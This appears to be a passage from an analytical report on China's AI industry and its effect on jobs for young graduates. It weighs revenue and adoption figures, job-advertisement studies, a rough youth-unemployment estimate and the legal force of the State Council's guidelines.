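Revenue counts the chips three times, once in each firm's sales. If the chips were imported, their 30 million yuan would not belong in China's GDP at all. Dividing an industry's revenue by GDP can therefore greatly overstate its share of the economy. China's digital industry had revenue of 38.3 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Zhang Yunming. That is equal to 27% of GDP, almost as much as mining, manufacturing and utilities together actually contribute (30%).

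If the 1.2 trillion yuan is revenue, and true revenue is not much higher, the AI industry's actual share of GDP must be below 0.9%. If value added is between a third and a half of revenue, the share is 0.3% to 0.4%. An industry of that size can grow by 40% a year and still do little to offset a fall in property investment.

### How many people the industry employs

There seems to be no official headcount for the core AI industry. China Daily's *Shanghai rising as leader in AI integration* (2026) reports that Shanghai has nearly 300,000 AI professionals, about a third of the national total. That implies roughly 900,000 nationwide, or about 0.2% of the urban labour force. This figure only approximates the industry's headcount, because some AI specialists work for banks or carmakers, and AI firms also employ accountants and sales staff.

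Even very fast growth from this base would create few jobs compared with the number of graduates. If the number of AI professionals rose by 40% in a year, the rate at which the industry reportedly grew in 2025, there would be 360,000 new jobs. Those jobs would employ about 3.5% of the roughly 10.3 million people in the class of 2026 who were probably looking for work, if every job went to one of them.

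Employment is likely to grow more slowly than revenue. The foundations segment grew by 59% in 2025, but much of its spending goes on chips and data centres. CAICT also anticipates unicorns (private companies worth over a billion dollars) with only a few employees each. The jobs are also concentrated geographically, with five regions accounting for more than 80% of the industry, while most graduates now start work in smaller cities.

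Data labelling may be open to more young people. Labellers mark up the data used to train AI models, for example by drawing a box around each pedestrian in a street photograph. The basic work needs little training. Xinhua reports that by December 2026 the National Data Administration had set up a labelling network of seven pilot cities and 32 others, but does not give the number of workers. AI is also taking over part of this work. CAICT reports that automatic data generation and joint labelling by people and machines are becoming more important, and that demand is shifting to specialised data for fields like medicine and finance. School leavers lack the knowledge to do specialised work such as labelling tumours.

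The government also added AI engineering technicians to its official list of occupations in 2019, and AI trainers, a category that includes data labellers, in 2020. The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security's *人工智能工程技术人员国家职业技术技能标准(2021年版)* (2021) sets out the skills AI engineering technicians need at three grades, from junior to senior. Recognition gives colleges a standard to teach to and workers a certificate to show employers. It doesn't create vacancies, so the number of new occupations doesn't indicate the number of jobs.

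### What job advertisements show

Xinhua reported that AI job postings on Maimai rose 789.47% in a year, to about 8.9 times the earlier number. It did not give a starting number, so the absolute increase is unknown, and the figure covers only the platform's "new economy" postings. Zhaopin, another recruitment site, reported strong demand for AI engineers, including in carmaking and intelligent driving, but Xinhua gave no number for that either.

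Absolute numbers do exist elsewhere. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) counts online advertisements in mainland China that ask for AI skills.

| Year | Advertisements asking for AI skills |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 619,000 |
| 2019 | 457,000 |
| 2020 | 461,000 |
| 2021 | 768,000 |
| 2022 | 766,000 |
| 2023 | 368,000 |
| 2024 | 374,000 |
| 2025 | 494,000 |

The number rose by about a third in 2025 but was still about a third below its peak. It had halved in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, which PwC attributes to companies cutting costs after expanding aggressively. Demand for AI staff evidently depends on how well the technology sector is doing as well as on the technology itself.

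These totals cover only PwC's sample, not the whole country. Advertisements asking for AI skills made up 6.4% of the sample in 2025, so it had about 7.7 million advertisements in all. The ShanghaiTech researchers' collection of 743 million advertisements averages about 170 million a year. Even if many of those are duplicates, PwC's sample covers only a small part of the market, and PwC says it leans towards formal sectors such as finance and technology.

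Still, PwC's sample is a useful check on Maimai's figure. If AI advertisements in the sample had multiplied by 8.9 from their 2025 level, there would be 4.4 million of them, more than half of all the sample's advertisements that year. Growth on that scale across the whole market is implausible. Maimai's figure more likely reflects a narrow category, a small base or a change in how employers label their vacancies.

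Many "AI jobs" are also ordinary jobs with a new requirement. PwC separates developer jobs, which require advanced AI skills, from user jobs, which require only AI literacy or applied skills. User jobs rose by almost 90,000 in 2025 and developer jobs by about 30,500, so user jobs accounted for roughly three-quarters of the increase. A company that starts requiring chatbot skills for a marketing assistant vacancy adds to the count of AI jobs without creating another vacancy.

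### Which manufacturers the 30% covers

The Chinese text of Li's remarks confirms that the adoption rate covers only manufacturing firms above designated size (规上制造业企业). In English, RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026) refers to "large-scale industrial enterprises", which would also include mines and power companies, and CGTN omits the size threshold. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) gives both the sector and the threshold correctly.

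"Large-scale" is also misleading, because the threshold is only 20 million yuan (about 3 million US dollars) in annual revenue. A workshop with 30 employees qualifies if its revenue averages 700,000 yuan per employee. Firms below the threshold have less money for new technology, so the adoption rate for all Chinese manufacturers is probably below 30%.

Li did not say what a firm must do to count as having adopted AI, so readers cannot tell whether 30% is high or low. A single camera that checks bottle caps or a chatbot subscription in the sales office might be enough. A stricter definition could require AI to run part of the production line.

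There is also no good evidence of how the rate has changed since. In December 2026 Wei still put it at over 30%, and Xinhua wrote that adoption had passed this level since the launch of a special initiative on AI in manufacturing. But MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) is dated 25 December 2025 and appeared online on 7 January 2026. The initiative can't have produced a rate that Li had already given for the end of 2025, so Wei was probably repeating the old figure.

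The share of firms using AI also doesn't measure how many workers AI affects. In a hypothetical group of ten factories, for example, three could have 2,000 workers each and the other seven 100 each, for a total of 6,700 workers.

| Which factories adopt AI | Share of factories | Workers in those factories | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three large ones | 30% | 6,000 | 90% |
| Three small ones | 30% | 300 | 4% |

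Most workers in a factory that uses AI may never encounter it. If the three large factories use AI only for quality inspection, and inspectors make up 2% of their staff, it affects 120 people, or less than 2% of all the workers.

Other figures on AI in Chinese manufacturing measure different things.

| Firms covered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers above designated size, end of 2025 | Have adopted AI | Over 30% |
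| "Key industries", reported in October 2026 | Adoption, not defined | Over 80% |
| 200 manufacturers in Hefei, 2026 | Have reduced costs with AI | 44.0% |
| The same manufacturers in Hefei | Have AI innovations of their own | 33.7% |
| 15 model factories chosen by the government | Share of business activities in which they use AI | Over 70% |

The Hefei survey is the most informative because it measured results. An NBS survey team carried it out, and China Information News, the bureau's newspaper, published the findings in August 2026. Firms that had reduced costs with AI saved 7.1% on average, which works out at about 3% across the whole sample. Hefei is one of China's main AI centres and home to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, so adoption is probably lower in most other cities. The published results do not separate wage savings from savings on materials or energy.

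### What AI does in factories

Quality inspection is one of the most common uses of AI in factories. A camera photographs each product, and a model trained on pictures of earlier defects identifies the faulty ones. CAICT describes a textile company whose system finds more than 98% of defects, far more than human inspectors do. Zhang Yunming cited an appliance maker whose inspection system is 99.98% accurate and has raised output per person by 275%. At that rate, 27 people can do work that took 100, so the factory needs fewer inspectors unless its output grows almost fourfold. However, the gain presumably applies to only one part of the plant, and the ministry presumably chose an example with unusually strong results.

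Other systems control machines and probably replace few people directly. In one chip factory, an AI controller adjusts the etching process as it runs and has reduced unevenness from ±5% to ±1.5%. A steel mill's model predicts the width of hot-rolled steel to within two millimetres 83% of the time. An appliance maker's system recommends settings for 85 moulding machines when workers change the mould. At a petrochemical plant, however, AI control reduced operators' routine adjustments by 90%, so the plant could eventually need fewer operators on each shift.

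Some factory uses affect graduates' work more directly. Carmakers use AI to simulate how air flows around a new model. More than 94% of the simulations come within 3% of wind-tunnel results. Each run costs 60% less, and the work takes a tenth to a hundredth of the time. A chemistry institute in Dalian has a robot system that tests catalysts more than ten times as efficiently as people. Junior engineers and laboratory assistants do much of this kind of work, although cheaper tests may lead companies to run more of them.

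CAICT also examined where industrial companies use large models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The share of uses in production rose from 18.8% to 25.9%, but the largest share was still in operations management, which covers tasks like scheduling, data analysis and support for managers' decisions. So even manufacturing companies use the newest form of AI most for desk work that graduates might do.

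These are success stories, but CAICT itself describes difficult and shallow adoption as a continuing bottleneck. It found that data at several large state-owned companies were repetitive, badly formatted or unrelated to the task. A company with such data may buy an AI system and be counted as an adopter long before the system changes anyone's work.

### AI Plus and its targets

The government is pushing companies to use more AI. The State Council (2025) launched the AI Plus policy in a document dated 21 August 2025 and published five days later. The policy covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. Its target is for more than 70% of the relevant users to have "new generation" smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. AI agents are software that carries out multi-step tasks with little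 supervision.

The document does not specify who counts as a user, so the percentages could refer to people, households, companies or devices. Its list of smart devices includes phones, computers, cars, robots, home appliances and wearables. Companies shipped more than 100 million AI phones, computers and similar devices in the first half of 2026, so the government could come close to the 70% target mainly because people replaced their old phones. The 30% adoption rate in manufacturing does not measure progress towards the target, and meeting the target would not mean that AI did 70% of anyone's work.

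The practical pressure on companies comes from other parts of the policy. AI Plus encourages them to build AI into their strategy, organisation and daily operations, and to create "AI-native" businesses designed around it. Eight government bodies issued the manufacturing initiative four months later. Li told reporters that combining AI with manufacturing was a compulsory question, not an optional one. China also has a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan.

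The State Council considered employment when it drew up AI Plus. It wanted agents used in jobs with labour shortages or high risks, and wanted to guide investment towards areas that could create many jobs. The October 2026 guidelines develop these ideas and add measures to slow adoption in some labour-intensive work. But the 2025 document has numerical targets for devices and agents and none for jobs, so local officials who want to show results have a clearer reason to promote adoption than to protect vacancies.

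Asked in January 2026 about possible job losses, Zhang Yunming replied that restructuring jobs does not mean eliminating them, and that earlier technological revolutions had raised similar fears but eventually created new jobs. The historical argument is reasonable over several decades, but it is less reassuring to someone who graduated in June 2026, because the new jobs may appear ten years after the old ones disappear and may require a different degree.

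### AI in offices and software firms

AI adoption in factories is a poor guide to adoption in the office jobs most graduates want, partly because the technology differs. A system that finds scratches on washing machines cannot draft a contract, and a law firm can start using a chatbot without buying machinery. AI use could therefore be growing much faster in offices than in factories, or already be more common there, without affecting the 30% figure.

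There appears to be no official AI adoption rate for Chinese offices or software firms, only partial indications. CAICT judges that services adopt AI fastest because they have plenty of data, constant contact with customers and standardised procedures. Its examples include credit checks, investment advice, customer service and legal advice. AI Plus also calls for wide use of agents in sectors including software, finance, business services and law.

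CAICT forecast that customers of China's public cloud services would use about 2,000 trillion tokens in 2025, roughly 17 times the 114 trillion used in 2024. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The most common uses included text processing, search, programming and marketing, which resemble junior office work, but also role play, which is mostly entertainment. A single agent can also use millions of tokens on one task, so the growth in tokens does not show how much the number of office workers using AI has grown.

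Coding agents can now turn a description of what a customer wants into finished code. CAICT expects them to reshape the whole software industry, and Alibaba, Baidu and iFlytek all offer coding tools. Many programmers learned the job by writing simple code and fixing small errors, so an effect on new entrants might be expected first in software. The industry was still growing and adding workers in 2026, but the official figures do not show how many of the added workers were new graduates.

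Employers' requirements are also changing. In PwC's sample, 10.7% of advertisements in technology, media and telecoms asked for AI skills in 2025. The share in government and the public sector was 11%, although that figure is based on few advertisements. In finance and government, the requirement appears mostly in junior posts. This may help graduates who can use AI well, especially when they compete with older applicants who can't.

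There is little evidence from individual workplaces, but it gives a better sense of scale. China Information News reports that in one district of Qingdao, AI has cut the time doctors need to read a medical scan from 30–50 minutes to 5–8 minutes. The property company China Jinmao uses a model to sort work orders and look up data, which saves each employee half an hour a day, according to CAICT.

Half an hour is about 6% of an eight-hour day. In the invented firm of 1,000 employees, that is the work of about 62 people. If the firm had no extra work and did not replace 62 of the 80 employees who leave each year, it would hire 18 people that year instead of 80. If employees used the time to go home earlier or to answer more customers, hiring would not change.

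## Evidence on AI and entry-level hiring in China

Researchers studying whether AI is changing whom Chinese firms hire rely mostly on job advertisements, which show the workers employers say they want but not those they hire.

### How AI can change hiring

Economists studying AI's effect on jobs usually start with tasks rather than occupations. A junior accountant might enter receipts, reconcile accounts and chase colleagues for missing invoices. AI could enter the receipts and speed up the reconciliation, but make no difference to chasing invoices. In their review, 李 and 王 distinguish between AI replacing tasks, supporting workers, creating new tasks and changing how firms combine tasks into jobs.

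If AI does the tasks that firms used to give to junior staff, firms need fewer junior staff. As in a slowdown, they can stop replacing those who leave, so vacancies fall first and headcount then falls slowly.

AI can also let experienced staff do more. A senior programmer who used to give simple functions to two juniors can instead generate them with a coding tool and check the result. Employers' demand would then shift from beginners to experienced staff. But AI may also help beginners catch up, which would make them more attractive to hire. *AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026) cites research in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by about 15% on average, with the largest gains among the less experienced.

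Lower costs may allow a firm to cut its prices, sell more and hire people for the work AI can't do. AI also creates new tasks, such as training models and checking their output.

| What AI does | Vacancies | Headcount | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does junior tasks | Fall for beginners | Falls slowly as people leave | Weakens for beginners |
| Helps senior staff do more | Shift towards experienced people | May not change | Rises for experienced people |
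| Lowers costs so that firms grow | Rise at firms that use AI | Rises if sales grow enough | Steady or rising |
| Creates new tasks | Appear in new kinds of work | Rises | High where few people have the skills |

Liu, Zhang and Tian (2025), in *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工*, derive a formula that weighs the tasks lost to AI against the extra sales. In simplified notation:

change in demand for full-time staff = E × [−1 + (k − 1) × s × c]

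E is the share of full-time employees' tasks that AI and flexible workers can together take over, and k is the percentage by which sales volume rises when unit costs fall by 1%. Full-time employees start with a share s of all the firm's tasks, and c is the average saving on each task they lose.

Suppose E is 20%, s is 90%, c is 30% and k is 2. Demand for full-time staff then falls by 0.2 × (1 − 0.27), or about 15%. For the firm to need as many full-time staff as before, k would have to be about 4.7, meaning that a 1% cut in costs raises sales by nearly 5%. Few firms can expect customers to respond that strongly. Growth can make up for lost tasks more easily when the saving on each task is larger.

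### Are employers advertising fewer posts for beginners?

Zhang Dandan, the economist who produced the 46.5% estimate, argued in June 2026 that employers were freezing or reducing entry-level recruitment instead of dismissing staff, according to Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026). Zhang added that where firms did lay off small numbers of people, many soon found other work. This fits the steady unemployment rate among Chinese workers over 30. But Zhang was describing the global labour market in an interview, and a freeze caused by weak sales rather than AI would look the same.

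He Qin and Li Xinyue (2026) provide more direct evidence on beginners in China in *生成式人工智能与企业劳动力需求结构分化*. They took a sample of advertisements from the recruitment site Zhaopin for 2022 and 2023 and gave each occupation an AI exposure score. They then compared how the number of people employers wanted per advertisement changed after the release of ChatGPT in more and less exposed occupations. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any change that affects all occupations equally.

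The number of people employers wanted fell by about 12% for each extra point of exposure. (One point is slightly less than the average gap between hands-on service work, such as repairs, and routine office work.) The fall was about 18% in routine jobs and 6% in other jobs. Within routine jobs, it came entirely from posts asking for less than a year's experience, where the number wanted fell by about 22%. This is the pattern to expect if AI does junior tasks, as the table shows.

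But the timing makes the result hard to interpret. China ended most of its pandemic controls in December 2022, the month He and Li's "after" period begins. Reopening revived demand for cooks, drivers and other workers whose jobs have low exposure scores, which could produce the same pattern without any effect from AI. He and Li checked that hiring in more and less exposed occupations had followed similar trends before December 2022, but this can't rule out a second shock in the same month. OpenAI also did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and domestic chatbots had been generally available for only four months when the data end.

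He and Li's sample is also small, with 7,339 advertisements, only about 1,400 of them from before ChatGPT's release. It excludes campus recruitment and internships, through which many graduates find their first job.

Liu, Zhang and Tian used a far larger dataset of over 200 million job advertisements from more than 200 recruitment sites between 2014 and 2024. When a firm's AI exposure rose by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), it posted about 3.6 fewer full-time advertisements a year asking for under three years' experience and 22.9 more asking for three years or more. Total full-time advertising therefore rose by about 19 posts per firm a year, while the share aimed at beginners fell.

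That pattern is consistent with AI helping experienced staff do more, but it could also result from how Liu and colleagues measure exposure. They calculate a firm's exposure from the jobs it advertises, so a growing firm that starts recruiting senior programmers becomes more "exposed" even if nobody there uses AI.

Liao, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *大语言模型对劳动力需求的影响*, found a similar shift among publicly listed companies. They compared job advertisements from the year before and the year after Chinese language models appeared. The companies offered higher pay and asked for more education and years of experience.

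Beginners may also face more competition for the remaining jobs. *How is AI reshaping the employment market?* (Zhang and Li, 2025) reports that after ChatGPT's release, occupations highly exposed to AI, such as data analysis, attracted more applications, and employers replied to a smaller share of them. Fewer people applied for jobs below their level of education in these occupations, possibly because the advertisements described the required skills more precisely.

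#### Posts asking for one to three years' experience

The researchers at ShanghaiTech University who collected 743 million job advertisements also scored the tasks in them for AI exposure. For each group of posts, they calculated a slope showing how advertising changed as exposure rose. The further a slope is below zero, the more sharply employers reduced advertising in exposed occupations. Yicai's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026), a summary of the findings, gives these slopes:

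| Posts | Slope |
|---|---|
| Asking for 1 to 3 years' experience | −0.25 |
| Asking for 5 to 10 years' experience | −0.05 |
| Paying 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month | −0.31 |
| Asking for an associate degree or less | −0.23 |
| Asking for a bachelor's degree | −0.16 |
| Asking for a master's degree | −0.11 |

Chen Qin, the project's chief data scientist, called the pressure on jobs requiring one to three years' experience "a structural fact", according to Yicai's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market But ‘Job Disappearance’ Is False Proposition* (2026). The researchers attribute this pressure to the routine work, such as data entry and basic bookkeeping, that firms once used to train newcomers.

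The finding concerns jobs that ask for one to three years' experience, which new graduates do not have. Only 19% of advertisements in the wider collection ask for that much, while 49% set no experience requirement and another 21% ask for less than a year. The finding is therefore mostly about people looking for their second job, and it may help to explain why unemployment has risen among people aged 25 to 29. It applies to new entrants only if employers would also have considered a good graduate for those posts.

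ShanghaiTech researchers also estimated the shortfall in job advertisements for exposed occupations by comparing them with the least exposed on-site jobs, using the last four months of 2023 as the baseline. The shortfall was 2.6% in 2024, 30.1% in 2025 and 16.9% in early 2026, or 13.59 million advertisements (15.1%) over the whole period. According to the researchers, firms panicked in 2025, cut more posts than AI could replace, and then started recruiting again.

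A boom in the comparison jobs could also have caused part of the shortfall. Food delivery riders' share of all advertisements rose by 1.61 percentage points between late 2023 and early 2026, and couriers' share by 0.97 points, according to the full report from ShanghaiTech University. Riders' work has a low exposure score, so it may be in the comparison group. If it is, an increase in advertisements for riders would produce a relative shortfall in office jobs even if firms advertised as many of those as before.

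The same report shows general factory workers losing 1.67 points of share, more than accountants (0.68) or customer service staff (0.96). Language models are unlikely to be the reason, because factory workers have low exposure. ShanghaiTech warns against treating the shortfall as the share of jobs that AI has replaced.

#### Looking inside 750 million advertisements

*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same database, extended to 752.6 million advertisements from January 2022 to June 2026. It also has the same lead author, Chen Qin, so it examines the same evidence more closely but does not independently confirm it.

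Chen and colleagues compared 962 occupations on the two largest platforms between the last quarter of 2023 and the first four months of 2026. Their main estimate is a slope of −1.33 for the change in the log of an occupation's share of job advertisements against its AI exposure, which is scored from 0 to 1. Accountants score about 0.49 and delivery riders about 0.15, so the slope predicts a fall of about 36% in accountants' share relative to riders'.

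Changes varied widely around this average, and exposure accounts for only about 6% of the differences between occupations (a correlation of −0.25). An occupation's share can also fall without its number of advertisements falling. Accountants, for example, lose share if advertising for riders grows faster.

Tasks exposed to AI became rarer in job advertisements mainly because employers advertised less for the occupations that include them. Job descriptions within the remaining occupations hardly changed. This does not fit well with ShanghaiTech's headline claim that AI reorganises work instead of eliminating jobs. By contrast, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) attributes about 40% of the decline in exposure in the United States since late 2023 to employers rewriting the tasks within jobs.

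Chen and colleagues also tested whether troubled industries explained the pattern. When they excluded property, construction, and information and software, the average exposure of advertised work to AI still declined. But they do not claim that AI caused the decline. Sales jobs were among those that shrank most, as they would in any period of weak demand.

#### New AI jobs

Growth in AI vacancies has not made up for these losses. On the job platform Zhaopin, AI-related hiring has surged since ChatGPT's release, while openings in editing and customer service have shrunk, according to Caixin's *AI Drives a Two-Way Shift in China’s Labor Market, Survey Shows* (2026). On Boss Zhipin, another platform, growth in monthly AI postings rose from 8.5% in 2023 to 74.1% in 2025. Yet Caixin's *China’s AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026) cites a careers officer at a leading university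 in East China who said overall hiring and average pay in spring 2026 were worse than in the two previous years.

ShanghaiTech found few new job titles between 2023 and 2026. Job advertisements for specialists in large language models and robotics increased slightly, but those for algorithm engineers as a whole fell because firms wanted fewer people for older work such as recommendation systems. Graduates who trained in these older areas of AI may therefore have had no better job prospects than accountants.

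### Flexible work and pay

AI may affect the kind of contract beginners get, as well as their chance of being hired. Liu, Zhang and Tian found that a rise of one standard deviation in a firm's AI exposure increased the share of its job advertisements offering flexible work by 1.13 percentage points. The average share was 3.2%, so this was an increase of about a third. They argue that AI simplifies some tasks enough for cheaper temporary workers to do them with its help. In support, they show that flexible jobs in more exposed occupations required slightly fewer skills.

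Their own figures suggest that flexible posts replaced few of the lost full-time ones. Among posts paying 8,000 yuan a month or less, each firm placed about 15.2 fewer full-time advertisements and only 1.2 more flexible ones. Among posts asking for under three years' experience, each firm placed 3.6 fewer full-time advertisements and 0.09 more flexible ones.

The category of flexible work is also broad, covering student internships, outsourced work and rehired pensioners. An internship may lead to a permanent job, while a series of temporary contracts may not. Because flexible workers count as employed, a shift toward flexible work could hurt new entrants without raising the unemployment rate.

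Studies of pay have produced conflicting results. Fang, Lin and Liu counted 1.6 million AI job postings by city from 2016 to 2024 and matched them with wages from a national household survey. For every extra 1,000 AI postings in a city, wages were about 0.2% to 0.3% higher. Women's wages were 0.5% to 0.7% higher, mostly in service jobs, while men's showed no measurable change. But the wage data end in 2022, so they can't capture the effect of chatbots on junior work. They also cover people who already have jobs, and wages may be higher in cities that recruit AI engineers for other reasons.

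In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 5 million Beijing job postings from 2018 to 2024 and scored each neighbourhood by how exposed its 2018 jobs were to generative AI. After ChatGPT's release, posted pay fell by about 13% for each standard deviation of exposure. The gap was 17.5% in 2023 and smaller in 2024, when it was no longer statistically significant. Highly skilled jobs still became more concentrated in the more exposed neighbourhoods.

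The researchers suggest that AI made skilled work easier while more graduates competed for it. However, pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods had peaked in 2021, the year of the restrictions on internet platforms and well before ChatGPT. He and colleagues tried to remove the effects of those restrictions, the pandemic and the property downturn, and their estimate barely changed. These shocks are still difficult to separate using data from one city's neighbourhoods that covers only two years after ChatGPT.

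He and Li, by contrast, found that posted pay across China rose by about 6% for each point of exposure. Higher average pay can be a sign that junior posts are disappearing. If a firm advertises one job at 6,000 yuan a month and another at 12,000, the average is 9,000. If it stops advertising the first, the average rises to 12,000, even though the pay for the second job hasn't changed. Consistent with this, ShanghaiTech's data show that posted pay rose by 5.7% for accountants and 14.8% for Java programmers while both occupations lost share.

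ShanghaiTech's finding that demand grew for AI-exposed jobs paying over 50,000 yuan a month is doubtful. Chen and colleagues left that pay band out of their analysis of the same advertisements because one platform had recorded some annual salaries as monthly ones.

### Why the studies disagree

By contrast, an earlier study by Peng (2024), *人工智能应用与企业就业吸纳*, found that AI use increased employment at listed companies. Peng measured AI use from the text of their annual reports. Companies became more productive, expanded and hired more people, but only where customers responded strongly to lower prices and the technology suited the company's work. These conditions also matter in Liu, Zhang and Tian's formula.

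Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measures.

| Study | Measure of AI | Outcome | Latest outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng | Text of annual reports | Employees of listed companies | 2024 or earlier |
| Fang and colleagues | AI job postings in a city | Wages | 2022 |
| He and Li | Exposure of occupations | People wanted per advertisement | 2023 |
| Liu and colleagues | Exposure of a firm's advertised jobs | Number and type of advertisements | 2024 |
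| He and colleagues | Exposure of Beijing neighbourhoods | Posted pay | 2024 |
| ShanghaiTech; Chen and colleagues | Exposure of occupations | Advertisements | 2026 |

Of these studies, only Peng's counts firms' employees. The number of job advertisements can fall while employment stays the same, for example when fewer people resign and firms have fewer posts to refill. It can also rise without extra hiring if employers repeat the same notice every month. Peng's findings and those based on advertisements could therefore all be correct for the same firms.

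Most of the studies measure occupations' exposure to AI rather than employers' use of it. Any fall in accounting vacancies then looks like an effect of AI, even if the employers have no AI tools and the property downturn caused the fall. Peng's measure is closer to actual use, though a company may write about AI to impress investors before its staff use it much.

Listed companies are also unusual because they are mostly large and can grow by taking customers from smaller rivals. Peng found that employment fell at firms in the same industry that did not use AI, so a rise at listed companies does not show that total employment rose. A listed company could also expand overall while hiring fewer beginners. Peng found that AI use reduced the share of employees with mid-level skills and the share doing routine tasks.

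A weak effect before 2025 is also little guide to 2026, because AI can now complete much longer tasks. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites figures in which the length of task that leading AI models can complete half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024. Through 2024, a junior programmer's employer could buy a tool that suggested lines of code, but not an agent able to finish a long software task alone. Liu, Zhang and Tian based their exposure scores on patents, many of them for older uses such as image recognition. Of the Chinese studies here, only ShanghaiTech's and Chen and colleagues' include data from 2026, and neither counts people who were hired.

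### Evidence from American payrolls

Researchers in the United States can count employees directly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. In the August 2026 update, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs, compared with 15% a year earlier. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

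These results match Zhang Dandan's description of a hiring freeze. But Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in American occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and closely followed the rise in interest rates. Once they allowed for interest rates, exposure after the release explained almost nothing more. Graduates from 2021 onwards were also less likely than earlier classes to start in exposed jobs.

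Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the payroll gap they measured kept widening until June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The unemployment records used by Frank and colleagues end in October 2025 and exclude most new graduates, who often can't claim unemployment insurance. However, the payroll gap shrinks after adjusting for education and is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present the gap as an estimate of what AI caused.

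OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American companies, which found that entry-level headcount grew by 12% at those investing most in AI. This shows that entry-level hiring can grow alongside heavy spending on AI, but not that AI creates junior jobs, since fast-growing companies may both buy more AI and hire more people.

The American figure of 19% may not apply to China. American firms save more by replacing junior programmers with software because their junior programmers cost far more than Chinese ones. China also has more factory jobs, which language models affect less. Frank and colleagues' main alternative explanation, higher interest rates, does not apply to China, where rates fell over these years, but the property downturn and restrictions on platforms could have had a similar effect. Chinese employers also had a growing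 number of graduates to choose from, which made it easier to require experience, regardless of AI.

### A rough estimate of the effect on youth unemployment

None of these studies estimates how many young people in China are unemployed because of AI. A simple calculation can show what range is possible. In September 2026 about 82 of every 100 young people in the urban labour force had jobs, so:

added youth unemployment (in points) = 82 × s × f × r

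Here s is the share of young workers' jobs that are entry-level and exposed to AI, f is the fall in hiring for those jobs because of AI, and r is the share of people missing out on those jobs who remain unemployed rather than find other work.

In the middle case, s is 27%, because ShanghaiTech classes 26.6% of advertisements as highly exposed jobs that depend little on human judgement or presence. The fall in hiring is 15%, from ShanghaiTech's total shortfall, and r is 50%, which is a guess. The result is 82 × 0.27 × 0.15 × 0.5, or about 1.7 points, which is about 500,000 people in a young urban labour force of 30 million.

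| Assumption changed | Low value | Result (points) | High value | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in exposed entry-level jobs | 15% | 0.9 | 33% | 2.0 |
| Fall in hiring because of AI | 5% | 0.6 | 30% | 3.3 |
| Share who remain unemployed | 25% | 0.8 | 100% | 3.3 |
| All three | – | 0.2 | – | 8.1 |

The low value for exposed jobs allows for the overrepresentation of office jobs in online advertisements. The high value is the 33.2% of advertisements that ShanghaiTech classes as highly exposed, whether or not the work also depends on people. A 5% fall in hiring would mean that most of ShanghaiTech's shortfall came from weak demand or the boom in delivery work. A 30% fall attributes all of the shortfall in 2025, the worst year, to AI.

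The highest result is more than fifty times the lowest, a range too wide to show how much AI matters. The top of the range is implausible because the youth unemployment rate rose only slightly from 2024 to 2026. If AI had added eight percentage points, other causes of unemployment would have had to ease by nearly as much, but property and investment were getting worse. AI could also have reduced youth unemployment, if lower costs led firms to hire more beginners than AI replaced.

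The calculation also assumes that a lasting fall in hiring reduces the number of young people in these jobs by the same percentage. Most workers under 25 started their jobs recently, so the assumption is reasonable if hiring has been low for several years. If hiring fell for only one year, and half of the young people in these jobs were hired that year, the effect would be half as large.

Evidence is most limited on how many people remain unemployed. If most graduates who can't get accounting jobs deliver meals instead, AI could close off many office careers while adding only a few tenths of a percentage point to the youth unemployment rate.

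## What the guidelines do about these conditions

The State Council issued the guidelines without a reliable estimate of how many vacancies AI had closed, and one of the 18 tasks is to survey the subject. The full Chinese text, which Yicai reprinted from the government's website, mentions graduates and other young people only once, in the ninth task, which covers AI training.

### Legal force

An "opinions" document is neither a law nor an administrative regulation. The General Office addressed this one to provincial governments, ministries and other central agencies, not to companies. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a document of this rank cannot create a fine, so a labour inspector cannot punish a firm merely for ignoring it. Judges may cite such a document in their reasoning, but they need a statute or regulation to decide a case.

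The guidelines can still have an effect, because local officials answer to the central government for carrying them out and ministries can turn them into binding rules. The size of the effect depends partly on the wording, and the State Council used the word "encourage" 11 times in the 18 tasks.

| Type of provision | Examples |
|---|---|
| Instructions to officials | Assess the employment risk of certain AI projects; pay unemployment benefits in full and on time; survey AI's effect on jobs |
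| Duties firms already have by law | Pay wages, allow rest, keep workplaces safe |
| Encouraged | Universities to change courses faster; flexible workers to join the pension scheme for urban employees |
| To be explored or studied | Workers' rights when people and AI share a job; software that finds people who qualify for employment support |

The guidelines create no new legal duty for private employers. The best-known provision, a buffer period before people lose their jobs to AI, is among the weakest because the State Council only encourages companies to explore it.

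### Provisions for each condition

| Condition | Main provisions | Help for new entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Too few jobs | Support for AI firms and start-ups, special loans, new occupations | Only if the firms hire beginners |
| Skills that employers do not need | New courses, "micro-majors", training | Direct, but slow for full degrees |
| Displacement | AI first where labour is short or work is dangerous; caution in labour-intensive industries | Small |
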